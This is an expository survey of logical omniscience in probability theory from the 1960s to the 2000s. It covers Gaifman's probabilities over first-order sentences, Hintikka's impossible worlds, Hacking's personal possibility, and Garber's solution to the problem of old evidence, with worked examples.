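# Logical omniscience and probabilities over logic in philosophy, 1960s–2000s

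## Why probabilities over logical sentences require logical omniscience

Probability theory gives the standard account of how a rational person should hold uncertain beliefs and revise them given new evidence. It requires the person to be certain of every logical truth and to see every logical consequence of what they already know, which no human can do. Philosophers call this ability logical omniscience. From the 1960s to the 2000s, logicians and philosophers worked out where the requirement comes from, the benefits of accepting it, and how one might relax it while keeping the rest of the theory.

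The American statistician Leonard Savage, who had done much to make the account standard, set out the difficulty in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π can comply with the theory only by computing the digit first, since the definition of π allows only one answer and the theory requires a rational person to be certain of it. But the computation may cost more than the prize, and most people would not bother with it. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that people asked for the 10^100th digit would mostly give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10, even though nothing about the digit is random. Similarly, Yuan notes that before anyone tries any divisors, a reasonable guess for the probability that a large number N is prime is about 1/ln N, which is roughly 1 in 230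 for a number near 10^100. The standard theory forbids both estimates, even though they look sensible.

### Betting and certainty

A personal probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how confident a person is in a statement. One way to measure it is by the prices at which the person would bet. If my neighbour's personal probability for rain tomorrow is 0.3, then 30 cents is, for that neighbour, a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and the neighbour will buy or sell at that price. Write P(A) for the probability of a sentence A. A person's degrees of belief are coherent if they obey three rules:

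1. Logically equivalent sentences have the same probability.
2. A logical truth has probability 1.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Omniscience follows in two lines:

- If T is a logical truth, then P(T) = 1, by rule 2.
- If A entails B, then B is equivalent to "A, or else B without A", so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) ≥ P(A).

So a coherent person is certain of every theorem of logic and at least as sure of a consequence as of its premise. The first requirement comes directly from rule 2, which is supported by an argument that goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Anyone who breaks the rules is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the person finds acceptable one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. Someone who gives a logical truth a probability of only 0.9 will sell for 90 cents a ticket that is bound to pay out $1. Someone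 who gives A a probability of 0.6 and its consequence B only 0.5 will buy a $1 ticket on A for 60 cents and sell one on B for 50, which guarantees a loss of at least 10 cents. If A is true, so is B, and the two payouts cancel. If both are false, neither ticket pays out. If only B is true, the person owes another dollar.

The theory also has a rule for learning, conditionalization. On learning E, a person adopts the old probabilities conditional on E:

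P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

This is no help with the digit of π. The new probabilities obey the same three rules as the old ones, so the person was certain of each logical truth before learning anything and stays certain afterwards. Mathematicians do change their minds just by thinking longer and proving something new, and Yuan observes that conditionalization does not capture this kind of change. (A theorem that already has probability 1 cannot teach a coherent person anything.)

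Savage's bettor is technically open to a Dutch book. If the digit is 7, someone who sells a ticket on 7 for 10 cents loses 90 cents in every logically possible case, because the digit is 7 in all of them. But the bookmaker has to compute the digit to know which ticket to buy, so a bookmaker who knows no more than the bettor can't be sure of winning. Ian Hacking's reply to Savage, also from 1967, starts from what the bettor knows.

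### Gaifman's probabilities for first-order sentences

The best reason to accept logical omniscience is the amount of mathematics that comes with it. Most of that mathematics grew from *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964), by the logician Haim Gaifman. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had earlier set up a programme of assigning probabilities to the sentences of a formal language, but his language had a list of names, finitely many one-place predicates such as "is red", and no quantifiers ("for every x" and "there is an x"). It could express that the first, second and third ravens are black, but not that all ravens are. Carnap also required the probabilities to be symmetric, which Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, judge extremely restrictive. Gaifman (1964) dropped both limits by allowing arbitrary probabilities over all the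 sentences of a first-order language, which has names, predicates, the connectives "and", "or" and "not", and quantifiers over objects.

Quantifiers call for a fourth rule, since the first three leave the link between "something is F" and its instances too loose. Dana Scott and Peter Krauss later named it after Gaifman:

P(there is an x with F(x)) = sup P(F(a₁) or F(a₂) or … or F(aₖ)).

Here "sup" means the least upper bound over all finite lists a₁, …, aₖ of named things. So the probability that something has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n named things has it. Applying the Gaifman condition to the negation of F shows that the probability of a general law, "every x is F", is the greatest lower bound of the probabilities of "F(a₁) and … and F(aₖ)".

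The Gaifman condition suits languages in which everything has a name, as every natural number does. In other languages, it can give consistent sentences probability 0. Suppose a language has a single name, a. The sentence "a is not F, but something is" is consistent, since the F might be a second, nameless object. But its only named instance is "a is not F, and a is F", a contradiction, so the condition gives the sentence probability 0. Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012) note in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* that, in general, one cannot both keep the condition and give every satisfiable sentence a positive probability.

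Coherent values for the quantifier-free sentences alone then extend in exactly one way to all the sentences of the language. There is at most one extension because the values can be worked out one quantifier at a time. A sentence that begins with a single "there is" gets the least upper bound of the values of finite "or" sentences, which contain no quantifier and so already have values. A sentence that begins with a single "for every" gets the greatest lower bound of the values of finite "and" sentences. Sentences with two alternating quantifiers take their values from sentences with one, and so on. Proving that an extension exists takes more work. Gaifman and Snir do it, for languages about the natural numbers, by treating each quantifier-free sentence as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. The chosen values form a measure on those sets, and Carathéodory's theorem, a standard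 result in measure theory, extends this measure to all the sets that can be built from them by countable unions and complements. Every sentence of the language corresponds to one of these sets. If the language also has symbols for unknown functions, the probabilities of the possible values of f(n) must also add up to 1 for each such function f and each number n.

The proof also shows what the probabilities mean. A model is a complete interpretation of the language, a possible world in which every sentence is either true or false. P(A) is the measure of the set of models in which A is true or, loosely, the chance that A is true in a model drawn at random. Yuan credits Gaifman with the general result that an assignment giving probability 1 to every sentence of a theory is coherent exactly when it comes from a probability measure over the theory's models. On this interpretation, omniscience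 is hardly an extra assumption. A logical truth holds in every model, so its probability is the measure of the whole space, which is 1. If A entails B, every model of A is also a model of B, so P(A) cannot exceed P(B). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability*, probability theory in this form presupposes classical logic and extends it.

In 1966 Scott and Krauss extended the framework to a stronger logic that allows infinitely long "and" and "or" sentences. According to Howson's *Can logic be combined with probability?* (2009), Gaifman and then Scott and Krauss gave probability its own model theory, with notions of consistency and consequence that parallel those of deductive logic.

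This appeals to philosophers of science because one function now covers both the evidence and the laws it bears on, so they can prove theorems about learning from experience. Gaifman and Snir prove two. In the first, evidence arrives one simple sentence at a time, in a sequence rich enough to eventually tell any two worlds apart. Then, with probability 1, the conditional probability of every sentence in the language, however complicated, tends to 1 if the sentence is true and to 0 if it is false. In the second, if two people start with different probabilities but rule out the same things in advance, then with probability 1 their probabilities converge as the shared evidence grows. Gaifman and Snir caution that "with probability 1" means according to the person's own starting probabilities, and that without further assumptions there is no estimate of how long convergence takes. Both results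 assume logical omniscience, because they treat a sentence as nothing more than the set of worlds in which it is true.

### A run of heads

Coin tosses illustrate how these probabilities are calculated and how a starting probability can go wrong. Suppose the named things are an endless sequence of tosses, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, which the person takes to be fair and independent. The probability of at least one head in the first k tosses is 1 − 2^(−k). The least upper bound of these numbers is 1, so "some toss is heads" has probability 1. The corresponding rule for "all" gives "all tosses are heads" the greatest lower bound of the numbers 2^(−k), which is 0.

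If the coin comes up heads ten times, the conditional probability of "all tosses are heads" is 0 divided by 2^(−10), which is still 0. It is still 0 after a million heads, and the person still expects heads on the next toss with probability 1/2. Such a prior is called dogmatic because it gives probability 0 to a hypothesis that could be true, and no evidence can ever raise that probability. The convergence theorem still holds, but only because it allows exceptions in a set of worlds with prior probability 0, and the all-heads world is in that set.

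Suppose instead that the person gives half the starting weight to a world in which every toss is heads and spreads the other half over fair tossing as before. The probability of k heads in a row is now 1/2 + (1/2) × 2^(−k). The greatest lower bound of these numbers is 1/2, so "all tosses are heads" starts at 1/2. After n heads its probability is

(1/2) / (1/2 + (1/2) × 2^(−n)) = 2^n / (2^n + 1).

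One head raises the probability that the coin always lands heads from 1/2 to 2/3. Three heads in a row raise it to 8/9, and ten raise it to 1024/1025. After ten heads, the person expects heads on the eleventh toss with probability 2049/2050. A single tail at any point reduces the probability that the coin always lands heads to 0, leaving only the hypothesis that it is fair.

Hutter and colleagues give the general rule that favourable instances raise a law's probability towards 1 exactly when the law's initial probability is above 0 and the probabilities of finite conjunctions of its instances fall to that initial value. The second requirement is the Gaifman condition applied to the law. If the law had probability 1/4 but the conjunctions fell only to 1/2, the law's probability would never rise above 1/2, however many favourable instances were observed.

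The mixed prior is still dogmatic about many other hypotheses. For instance, it gives probability 0 to heads and tails alternating forever. One could give that world some weight too, and because a language has only countably many sentences, one could in principle do the same for every consistent sentence. One could list the consistent sentences, choose for each a world in which it is true, and give those worlds weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. No consistent sentence would then get probability 0. The difficulty lies in choosing the worlds. Gaifman and Snir show that less dogmatic priors must be harder to define, and that a prior with no dogmatism at all cannot be defined in the language of arithmetic.

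Their argument for computable priors (those whose values for quantifier-free sentences a program can approximate as closely as one likes) builds on an idea of Hilary Putnam's. For any such prior, one can construct a sequence of tosses that it predicts badly. If the prior gives heads a probability below 1/2, given the sequence so far, the next toss is heads; otherwise it is tails. Because the program only approximates these probabilities, the comparison needs a small margin of error. Still, however long the tosses follow the sequence, the prior never gives the next toss in it a probability much above 1/2. The prior therefore gives probability 0 to the law "the tosses follow this sequence", even though the law is consistent and a program can generate the sequence.

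Some other computable prior gives that same law probability 1, so each particular gap is easy to fill, but filling them all at once takes a prior that is harder to define. Gaifman and Snir rank priors by how many alternations of "for every" and "there is" it takes to define them in arithmetic, with the computable ones at the bottom. For any level, a single prior on the next level up gives positive probability to every hypothesis that has positive probability under some prior on the lower level. That prior has gaps of its own, which a prior one level higher can fill, but some gaps remain on every level. One is the hypothesis that the nth toss of a coin is heads exactly when the nth sentence of arithmetic, in a fixed numbering, is true. This hypothesis is consistent, but every prior definable in arithmetic gives it probability 0. If one did not, its values would yield a definition of arithmetical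 truth within arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski had shown to be impossible.

### Provable sentences and true sentences

In the general framework, a coherent person assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. If they also assign probability 1 to the axioms of a theory, they must assign it to everything provable from those axioms. They can still doubt mathematical truths that the axioms do not prove. Yuan's example is Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the natural numbers. A person can accept these axioms while remaining unsure whether they are consistent, because the axioms, if they are consistent, do not prove their own consistency. The person can later come to believe that the axioms are consistent and conditionalize on it.

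In Gaifman and Snir's stricter 1982 setting, every world contains the same natural numbers, with the same addition and multiplication, and worlds differ only in empirical matters such as which tosses land heads. A purely arithmetical sentence is therefore true in all worlds or in none, so it has probability 1 or 0, whether or not anyone could prove it. No formula of arithmetic can define the full probability function, since such a formula would pick out exactly the arithmetical truths, which no arithmetical formula can do. No computer program could match this theory's ideal reasoner, let alone a person.

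For Savage's bettor the difference between the two settings does not matter. A remote digit of π can be calculated in finitely many steps, and the axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove each step. If the digit is 7, then "the digit is 7" is provable and gets probability 1 in both settings. Even a person in the general framework who gives the axioms, and with them the digit, a probability below 1 must give probability 1 to the sentence "if these axioms hold, the digit is 7". That sentence is a truth of pure logic, so rule 2 applies to it even if writing out the proof would take longer than a lifetime. Gaifman's own 2004 theory differs from the earlier one on this point.

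## Hintikka and Hacking: counting logically impossible cases as possible

The philosophers Jaakko Hintikka and Ian Hacking both proposed that what counts as possible for a reasoner should include some cases that logic rules out. For example, someone who has not computed a remote digit of π can count all ten values as possible, although logic allows only one. Hintikka developed this idea for knowledge and Hacking for degrees of belief.

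### Hintikka's impossible worlds

Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) is the founding text of epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*. Hintikka represented what a person knows by the set of possible worlds compatible with that knowledge. Before the person looks out of the window, the set includes worlds where it is raining and worlds where it is dry. Seeing rain removes the dry ones. The person knows p exactly when p is true in every world that remains.

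Omniscience follows much as it did for probability. If a person knows p, then p is true in every remaining world. If p also entails q, then q is true in all of these worlds too, because they obey logic, so the person knows q. A logical truth holds in every world, so everyone knows it, however long it is.

In 1962 Hintikka accepted this result but gave "knows" a special meaning. Suppose someone claims to know the axioms of arithmetic but not whether some theorem is true. If they would accept an argument from the axioms to the theorem, they could not rationally go on denying that they know after hearing it. Hintikka called such a denial indefensible, and took the rules of epistemic logic to describe what a person can defend. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, objects that many proofs would persuade nobody, because they contain sentences too long for anyone to take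 in, and that some people reject the rules a proof uses, as intuitionist logicians reject parts of classical logic. Calling the denial indefensible whenever a proof exists, whether or not the person could follow it, would make the defence circular, since it gives no reason to think that people know what they could only in principle prove.

In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (1975), Hintikka kept the definition of knowledge but no longer assumed that every world compatible with what a person knows is logically possible. People cannot follow the consequences of their knowledge forever, so they have to allow for some worlds that contain a contradiction they haven't found. Hintikka described these impossible worlds using the urn models of the logician Veikko Rantala.

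An urn model treats each quantifier in a sentence as a draw from an urn that holds all the objects in the world. In an ordinary world, every object goes back after each draw, but in an impossible one, objects can disappear between draws. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and several black ones, and the red ball vanishes before the third draw. "Some ball is red" is true, because the first draw can produce the red ball. "Whatever the first two balls are, every third ball is black" is also true. The two sentences contradict each other if the stock of balls is fixed, but only someone who considers three draws in a row can notice. Hintikka measured a person's logical competence by the number d of nested quantifiers they can handle, and counted any urn model that behaves normally for d draws as possible for that person.

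A person with competence d can therefore fail to know a logical truth with more than d nested quantifiers. But as Jago points out, every logical truth built only from "and", "or" and "not" holds in all urn models, so everyone still knows all of these truths, including those with thousands of parts. Another problem is that a mathematician who proves a theorem with five nested quantifiers presumably has a competence of at least five, and so, in the model, knows every other logical truth with five or fewer, even those that have nothing to do with the theorem.

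### Hacking's bettors

Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) had already used a simpler idea that applies to one sentence at a time. A sentence is personally possible for someone who does not know that it is false. "The 10^100th digit of π is 3" and "The 10^100th digit of π is 4" are both personally possible for most people, although at least one of them contradicts the definition of π.

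Hacking defends this idea by pointing out that a bet pays only when people find out who has won. The earlier bettor buys a $1 ticket on A for 60 cents and sells one on its consequence B for 50. A bookmaker who knows that A entails B can see the guaranteed profit. If neither the bettor nor the bookmaker knows this, the trade looks to both like an ordinary gamble. For all they can tell, A might be true and B false, and the bettor would then collect $1 and owe nothing, for a net gain of 90 cents.

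So breaking the classical rules need not expose anyone to a loss that the people betting can foresee. Hacking replaced the rules about logical truth and logical exclusion with rules about knowledge:

1. If a person knows A, then P(A) = 1.
2. If a person knows that A and B are not both true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

A logical truth can now have a probability below 1 for a person who has not recognised it, and equivalent sentences can have different probabilities until the person learns of the equivalence. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, gives the example of the axiom of choice and Zorn's lemma, two principles of set theory. Before anyone had proved them equivalent, a mathematician could reasonably have been surer of one than of the other.

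The revised rules have their own Dutch book theorem. If a bettor breaks them, an opponent who knows at least as much can put together bets that are certain to make a profit. Someone who has proved a theorem but still sells tickets on it for less than they pay out will lose money to anyone else who knows the proof. An opponent who knows more than the bettor can be certain to win even if the bettor follows the rules. But someone who bets on a horse race after hearing the result can also be certain to win, and nobody concludes from this that the other bettor's beliefs about the horses were irrational.

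Hacking also held that a person can know p, and know "if p then q", without knowing q. Someone may know that today is a public holiday, and that the bank is closed if it is a public holiday, and still set off for the bank. Hacking's theory depends on this because, as Dogramaci explains, in first-order logic a chain of simple steps leads from any set of premises to each of its consequences. If people automatically knew whatever followed by one simple step from what they knew, they would also know whatever followed by two steps, then by three, and so on, until they knew every logical consequence of what they knew.

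### What a calculation is worth

If ignorance of logic breaks no rules, it is not obvious why anyone should bother to calculate. Hacking's answer was a theorem about free information that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. (Savage seems to have known the result by 1954, according to Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*.) Suppose someone has to choose between several options and can first learn the answer to a question at no cost. They will conditionalize on the answer and then choose whichever option has the highest expected value. Good's theorem is that

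expected value of choosing now ≤ expected value of learning the answer and then choosing.

The two sides are equal if no answer would change the choice. The right-hand side is larger if some answer with positive probability would make a different option strictly better. It is never smaller, because the person can ignore the answer and still choose any option they have now.

In the classical theory, the theorem gives no reason to do logic, because a coherent person expects to learn nothing from a calculation. Hacking's rules treat the result of a calculation as information like any other.

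Hacking's example concerns two products of binary numbers. Take 1101 × 1011 and 1110 × 1010, which in ordinary notation are 13 × 11 and 14 × 10. A person wins a prize for saying correctly which product is larger, or that they are equal, and starts with these probabilities:

| Answer | Probability | Prize if correct | Expected value of guessing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first is larger | 0.4 | $2 | $0.80 |
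| The second is larger | 0.4 | $2 | $0.80 |
| They are equal | 0.2 | $4 | $0.80 |

Any guess is worth 80 cents. Someone who does the multiplication will give the right answer whatever it turns out to be, and so expects to win

0.4 × $2 + 0.4 × $2 + 0.2 × $4 = $2.40.

The calculation is therefore worth up to $1.60. If each step costs 25 cents in time and effort, six steps cost $1.50, which leaves an expected gain of 10 cents over guessing. Seven steps cost $1.75, which is 15 cents more than the calculation is worth. The same reasoning applies to Savage's bettor. With a $1 prize and ten equally likely digits, a guess is worth 10 cents and knowing the digit is worth $1, so the bettor should compute the digit only if it costs less than 90 cents.

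But it also takes effort to work out that the calculation is worth $1.60. Perhaps the person should first check whether that effort is worthwhile, and before that whether the check is, and so on without end. Savage suspected that any theory that took the effort of thinking into account would run into this kind of paradox. Hacking's rules do not force anyone into the regress, because they apply only to what a person knows. Someone who has never asked whether a calculation is worth the effort breaks no rule by going ahead on a rough guess, and can stop at whatever level they have reached. However, the rules do not specify where to stop.

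### Accuracy and learning

Some philosophers doubt that losing bets shows much about whether a belief is rational. In 1998, James Joyce gave them another argument for the probability rules, based on how far a person's probabilities are from the truth, with a true sentence counted as 1 and a false one as 0. He argued that for any probabilities that break the classical rules, some alternative is closer to the truth in every logically possible world.

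Pettigrew applies Hacking's idea to this argument. Suppose a student gives probability 0.9 to a sentence that is a logical truth, and we measure error by the square of the distance from the truth. The student's error is 0.01 if the sentence is true and 0.81 if it is false. A probability of 1 would have an error of 0 if the sentence is true and 1 if it is false. Until the student rules out that the sentence is false, neither probability is better in every case. Once the student has proved the sentence, only the case where it is true is left, and 1 is better than 0.9.

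This also helps answer Dogramaci's complaint about Joyce's argument. Dogramaci says that nobody doubted that omniscient beliefs are more accurate, and that it doesn't follow that anyone is irrational for lacking them. Pettigrew's argument compares probabilities only across cases the person hasn't ruled out, so any improvement it requires is one that the person's own reasoning supports.

Pettigrew shows that, for a wide class of error measures, the accuracy argument and the betting argument allow the same probabilities. Both allow a person's probabilities exactly when one can assign weights that add up to 1 to the cases the person has not ruled out, so that each sentence's probability is the total weight of the cases in which it is true.

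For example, suppose a person has probabilities for three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact the sentence "A or B". Someone who has not looked at how the sentences are built has to allow for all eight combinations of true and false. What the rules demand then grows with what the person learns:

| What the person has learned | Cases left | What the probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
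| Nothing about how A, B and C are related | 8 | Any values from 0 to 1 |
| C is "A or B" | 4 | P(C) is at least as large as P(A) and P(B), and no larger than their sum |
| Also, A and B cannot both be true | 3 | P(C) = P(A) + P(B) |

Hacking's two rules concern a person's probabilities at a single moment, and Pettigrew adds a rule for changing them. Suppose a person knows that C is "A or B" and has P(A) = 1/4, P(B) = 2/3 and P(C) = 3/4. These values fix the weights of the four remaining cases: 2/12 for A and B both being true, 1/12 for A alone, 6/12 for B alone and 3/12 for neither. The person then completes a truth table and finds that A and B cannot both be true. They drop that case and scale up the other weights to 1/10, 6/10 and 3/10. The new probabilities are P(A) = 1/10, P(B) = 6/10 and P(C) = 7/10.

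Ordinary conditionalization does not cover this change, because the person had no probability for the sentence "A and B are both true". Pettigrew shows that anyone who plans to revise in some other way would accept a series of bets, some before the discovery and some after, that together lose money in every case they have not ruled out. In this example the three probabilities determine the weights, but in general several sets of weights fit the same probabilities, and a calculation can be worth more on one set than on another. Pettigrew's rule is that a person has to do the calculation if it is worth doing on every set that fits.

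### Do the revised rules demand too little?

A theory that allows for ignorance of logic may end up allowing any mistake in reasoning. Dogramaci raises this worry about a related proposal by the philosopher Robbie Williams, in which a person's possibilities are whatever might be true from that person's own point of view. Suppose a student follows a proof and is certain of all its premises but remains unsure of the conclusion. The student can say that, for them, the conclusion might still be false. Its being false then counts as a possibility, so the student has broken no rule. One can explain away any apparent mistake like this, so no one would ever count as breaking the rules.

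Dogramaci thinks that Hacking's version avoids the problem because it depends on what people know, which is not up to them in the same way. Pettigrew's version depends on what a person has ruled out, so it needs a separate defense. Pettigrew replies that ruling out a case and adjusting one's confidence are different processes, and the second can fail when the first succeeds. For example, a logic teacher who has derived a formula many times has ruled out its falsehood, and is irrational if some lapse leaves them only 50% confident in it. This reply works if there are facts about what someone has ruled out beyond how confident they are. Pettigrew leaves open what those facts are.

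Dogramaci notes that even with knowledge as the test, a person could too easily escape Hacking's rules by refusing to believe something, since nobody knows what they don't believe. Dogramaci therefore applies the rules to whatever a person is in a position to know, provided they have considered it or ought to have. The proviso comes from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who argued that people should not clutter their minds with pointless consequences, such as "birds fly or the moon is cheese". Someone who knows that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, and that they are near one, ought to conclude that they are in danger, but they have no similar duty to work out a theorem of number theory.

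The amendment needs a boundary around what a person is in a position to know. Dogramaci includes conclusions that follow by a simple step and excludes remote theorems for which the person has no proof. But a chain of simple steps connects the two, and Dogramaci does not define where on the chain the duty ends.

Pettigrew prefers to apply Good's theorem, by which a person should do any piece of reasoning whose expected benefit outweighs the effort it takes. One can fairly criticise them if they don't. A first-year student may reasonably be unsure of a law of logic that a teacher has derived a hundred times, because checking it would take the student far more effort. On the same view, a being that could reason instantly and without effort would have to be logically omniscient. It could still be ignorant of how many fish are in a lake, because counting them would take effort.

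The philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper object that Hacking's account does not describe which inferences people with limited minds can make. Pettigrew accepts that the account leaves this open and regards their work as a complement to it. The account explains when a proof is worth the effort of looking for it and gives a rule for revision once people have the proof, but it does not explain how a limited reasoner gets from one step of the proof to the next.

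Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, respond to Savage's problem instead by keeping the classical standard, under which anyone who is unsure of a theorem is incoherent, and measuring how incoherent the person is. A rate of incoherence compares the size of a guaranteed loss with the size of the bets that produce it. Someone who sells a $1 ticket on a theorem for 90 cents is certain to lose 10 cents, and someone who sells it for 50 cents is certain to lose 50, so the first is closer to coherence. The rate can therefore show that a person has improved by thinking even if they have not reached a proof, which Hacking's rules alone do not do. It is less useful as a guide while the question is still open, because a person who gives 0.9 to an unproved sentence would lose 10 cents per $1 ticket if the sentence is a theorem and 90 cents if it is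 a contradiction, and cannot tell which without settling the question.

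## Garber: learning a logical fact as evidence for a theory

Scientists often support a new theory with facts known long before anyone proposed it. In 1915, Einstein showed that general relativity explains why Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the sun, shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known about the extra shift for more than half a century, yet it became one of the main reasons to believe the new theory. In 1980, the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that the standard account of rational belief cannot explain this kind of support.

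On that account, a fact E supports a theory T for a person if P(T | E) is greater than P(T). Someone who already knows E has P(E) = 1, and therefore also P(E | T) = 1. By Bayes' theorem,

P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E) = P(T) × 1 / 1 = P(T).

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* explains, a known fact has probability 1, so it fits a theory and its negation equally well and cannot support either. Assuming that people are only nearly certain of the fact hardly helps, because Jeffrey (1983) proves in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that if P(E) is above 0.99, conditionalizing on E changes the probability of any theory by less than 0.01.

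Daniel Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) traces the trouble to logical omniscience. Garber separates the historical question of what raised Einstein's confidence in 1915 from the ahistorical question of why Mercury's orbit is still good evidence, long after physicists took it into account. On the ahistorical question, he suggests that E is good evidence if learning it would have raised the confidence of someone who didn't know it. Eells (1990), in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, doubts that anyone can say what people would have believed without E, since in some cases they would never have thought of the theory. Eells prefers to count E as evidence for T if learning E raised T's probability in the past. Neither answer explains why Einstein's confidence rose when he had known about the orbit all along, which is the question Garber sets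 out to answer.

### What Einstein learned

Glymour's conclusion is right when a scientist builds a theory to fit a known fact, because the theory's initial probability already reflects the fit. It looks wrong only when the scientist finds out later that the theory entails the fact. Garber therefore proposes that discovering the entailment raises the scientist's confidence in the theory. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, notes that Einstein had not used the shift in Mercury's perihelion to construct general relativity, and that he wrote of having heart palpitations when he found that the theory entailed it.

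A logically omniscient physicist would have seen the entailment as soon as the theory came to mind. Garber argues that assuming omniscience harms even the study of learning from experience, where philosophers had mostly accepted it as a harmless idealization. He also finds it absurd to treat ignorance of logic, but not ignorance of fact, as irrational. People who can't name the smallest prime above a million are no more irrational than people who don't know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

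The statistician I. J. Good had already suggested how probabilities might change when a person learns some logic. In Good's "evolving probability", someone who discovers that h entails e sets P(e | h) to 1 and then adjusts their other probabilities to restore coherence. Garber's first objection is that this doesn't determine the new probability of h. Suppose P(h) = 0.5 and P(h and e) = 0.3. After the discovery the two have to be equal, but the person can lower P(h) to 0.3, raise P(h and e) to 0.5, or raise both to 0.6. The discovery could therefore count against the theory h, make no difference to it, or support it.

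Garber also objects that people would have to learn facts about the world by conditionalization and facts about logic by a different rule. Using Good's rule for both would make ordinary learning just as indeterminate. The most serious objection is that the rule does not solve the problem of old evidence. If P(e) = 1, then P(e | h) is 1 both before and after the discovery, so the rule requires no change.

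Garber instead conditionalizes on the entailment itself, so the new probability of h is P(h | h entails e). This works only if "h entails e" can start with a probability between 0 and 1, which coherence seems to rule out. Hacking had allowed it by weakening the probability rules. Garber did not adopt this approach because it gives up much of the mathematics and introduces the disputed notion of knowledge into the theory.

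### A language for the problem at hand

A Dutch book must lose money in every possible state of the world, so what coherence demands depends on which states count as possible. On the view Garber calls global Bayesianism, Bayesian theory describes a scientific robot whose language can express all of science and mathematics. The possible states are then the logically possible ones, so coherence requires logical omniscience. Garber doubts that any such language exists and notes that working statisticians never use one. They assign probabilities to the few hypotheses and observations that matter to their problem.

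On Garber's own view, local Bayesianism, the theory is more like a pocket calculator. The user enters each hypothesis and each piece of evidence as an atomic sentence, whose internal structure plays no role in the calculation. The user can enter "h entails e" in the same way. A physicist knows what this sentence means and uses its meaning when choosing a starting probability, but the probability rules treat it as an atomic sentence, just like "it is raining".

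With three atomic sentences, h, e and [h entails e], there are eight combinations of true and false, and all eight count as possible. Coherence then allows any probability for [h entails e]. To make the sentence behave more like a claim of entailment, Garber adds a condition:

(K*) P(A and B and [A entails B]) = P(A and [A entails B]).

The case in which A is true, A entails B and B is false has probability 0, which rules out one of the eight combinations of truth values. Someone who is certain that A entails B must therefore be certain of "if A then B", and someone who learns that A entails two contradictory sentences must give A a probability of 0.

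Garber's second theorem shows that this condition does not bring omniscience back. It concerns a language with infinitely many atomic sentences and a further atomic sentence [A entails B] for every A and B that one can build from them with "and", "or" and "not". At least one coherent assignment satisfies (K*) and gives almost all of these entailment sentences a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The only exceptions say that a tautology entails a contradiction, and they get 0. (A tautology is a sentence that is true however one assigns truth values to its atomic parts.)

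The assignment that Garber constructs to prove this gives probability 1 only to tautologies, so it can't represent someone who knows about Mercury. His third theorem covers that case. Under mild restrictions on the logical form of h and e, for any values of P(h) and P(h entails e) strictly between 0 and 1, infinitely many coherent assignments have those values, satisfy (K*), give e a probability of 1, and make P(h | h entails e) greater than P(h).

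In Garber's example, P(e) = 1, while h and [h entails e] each have a probability of 0.4. Since e is certain, only four cases have any weight:

| | h entails e | h does not entail e | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

Discovering the entailment rules out the right-hand cases and raises the scientist's probability for h from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If the scientist had instead found that h does not entail e, the probability would have fallen to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17.

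In this example the scientist is certain that "if h then e" is true but unsure whether h entails e. These attitudes are compatible. In classical logic, "if h then e" is false only when h is true and e is false, whereas entailment requires the conditional to be valid, meaning true in every logically possible case. Anyone who is certain of Mercury's extra shift must therefore be certain that "if acupuncture works, Mercury's perihelion shifts" is true, but need not think that a theory of acupuncture entails anything about Mercury.

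Garber's rules allow the same doubt about tautologies. A person has to be certain of "if A and B, then A", but may be unsure of the atomic sentence that stands for the claim that "A and B" entails A. Garber admits that this looks odd and offers an optional extra rule that requires people to be certain of such entailments. He would lose little by adding it, because deriving a planet's orbit from a physical theory takes much richer logic than "and", "or" and "not".

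### When the discovery should raise confidence

Garber's third theorem shows that discovering an entailment can raise confidence in a theory, but not that it should. If the top left-hand cell of the table held 0.16 instead of 0.3, and the other cells changed to keep the same totals, the probability of h would stay at 0.4 after the discovery. With 0.1 in that cell, it would fall to 0.25. Garber notes that confidence rises exactly when the person thinks h more likely to entail e if h is true than if h is false. In the original table, those two probabilities are 0.75 and about 0.17. Garber could not find an informative general description of when one should expect the first to be higher.

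Jeffrey tried to explain when learning that a theory entails a known fact should raise confidence in the theory. He suggests that Newton expected a true theory of gravitation to entail the truth about the tides, whatever that turned out to be, so the theory gained support when it was found to do so. But if a theory of acupuncture entailed the correct value of the gravitational red shift, an effect of gravity on light, people should trust it less, because it would probably entail that value only by being inconsistent and therefore entailing everything.

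Write S for "h entails something about the tides" and R for "h entails the truth about the tides". Jeffrey's theorem says that R supports h if two conditions hold: the person is not already sure that h entails nothing false about the tides, and learning S would not make them more doubtful of h. A true theory entails no falsehoods, so S and R coincide whenever h is true, and P(h and R) = P(h and S). But S is more probable than R, because h might have entailed something false. Therefore

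P(h | R) = P(h and S) / P(R) > P(h and S) / P(S) = P(h | S) ≥ P(h).

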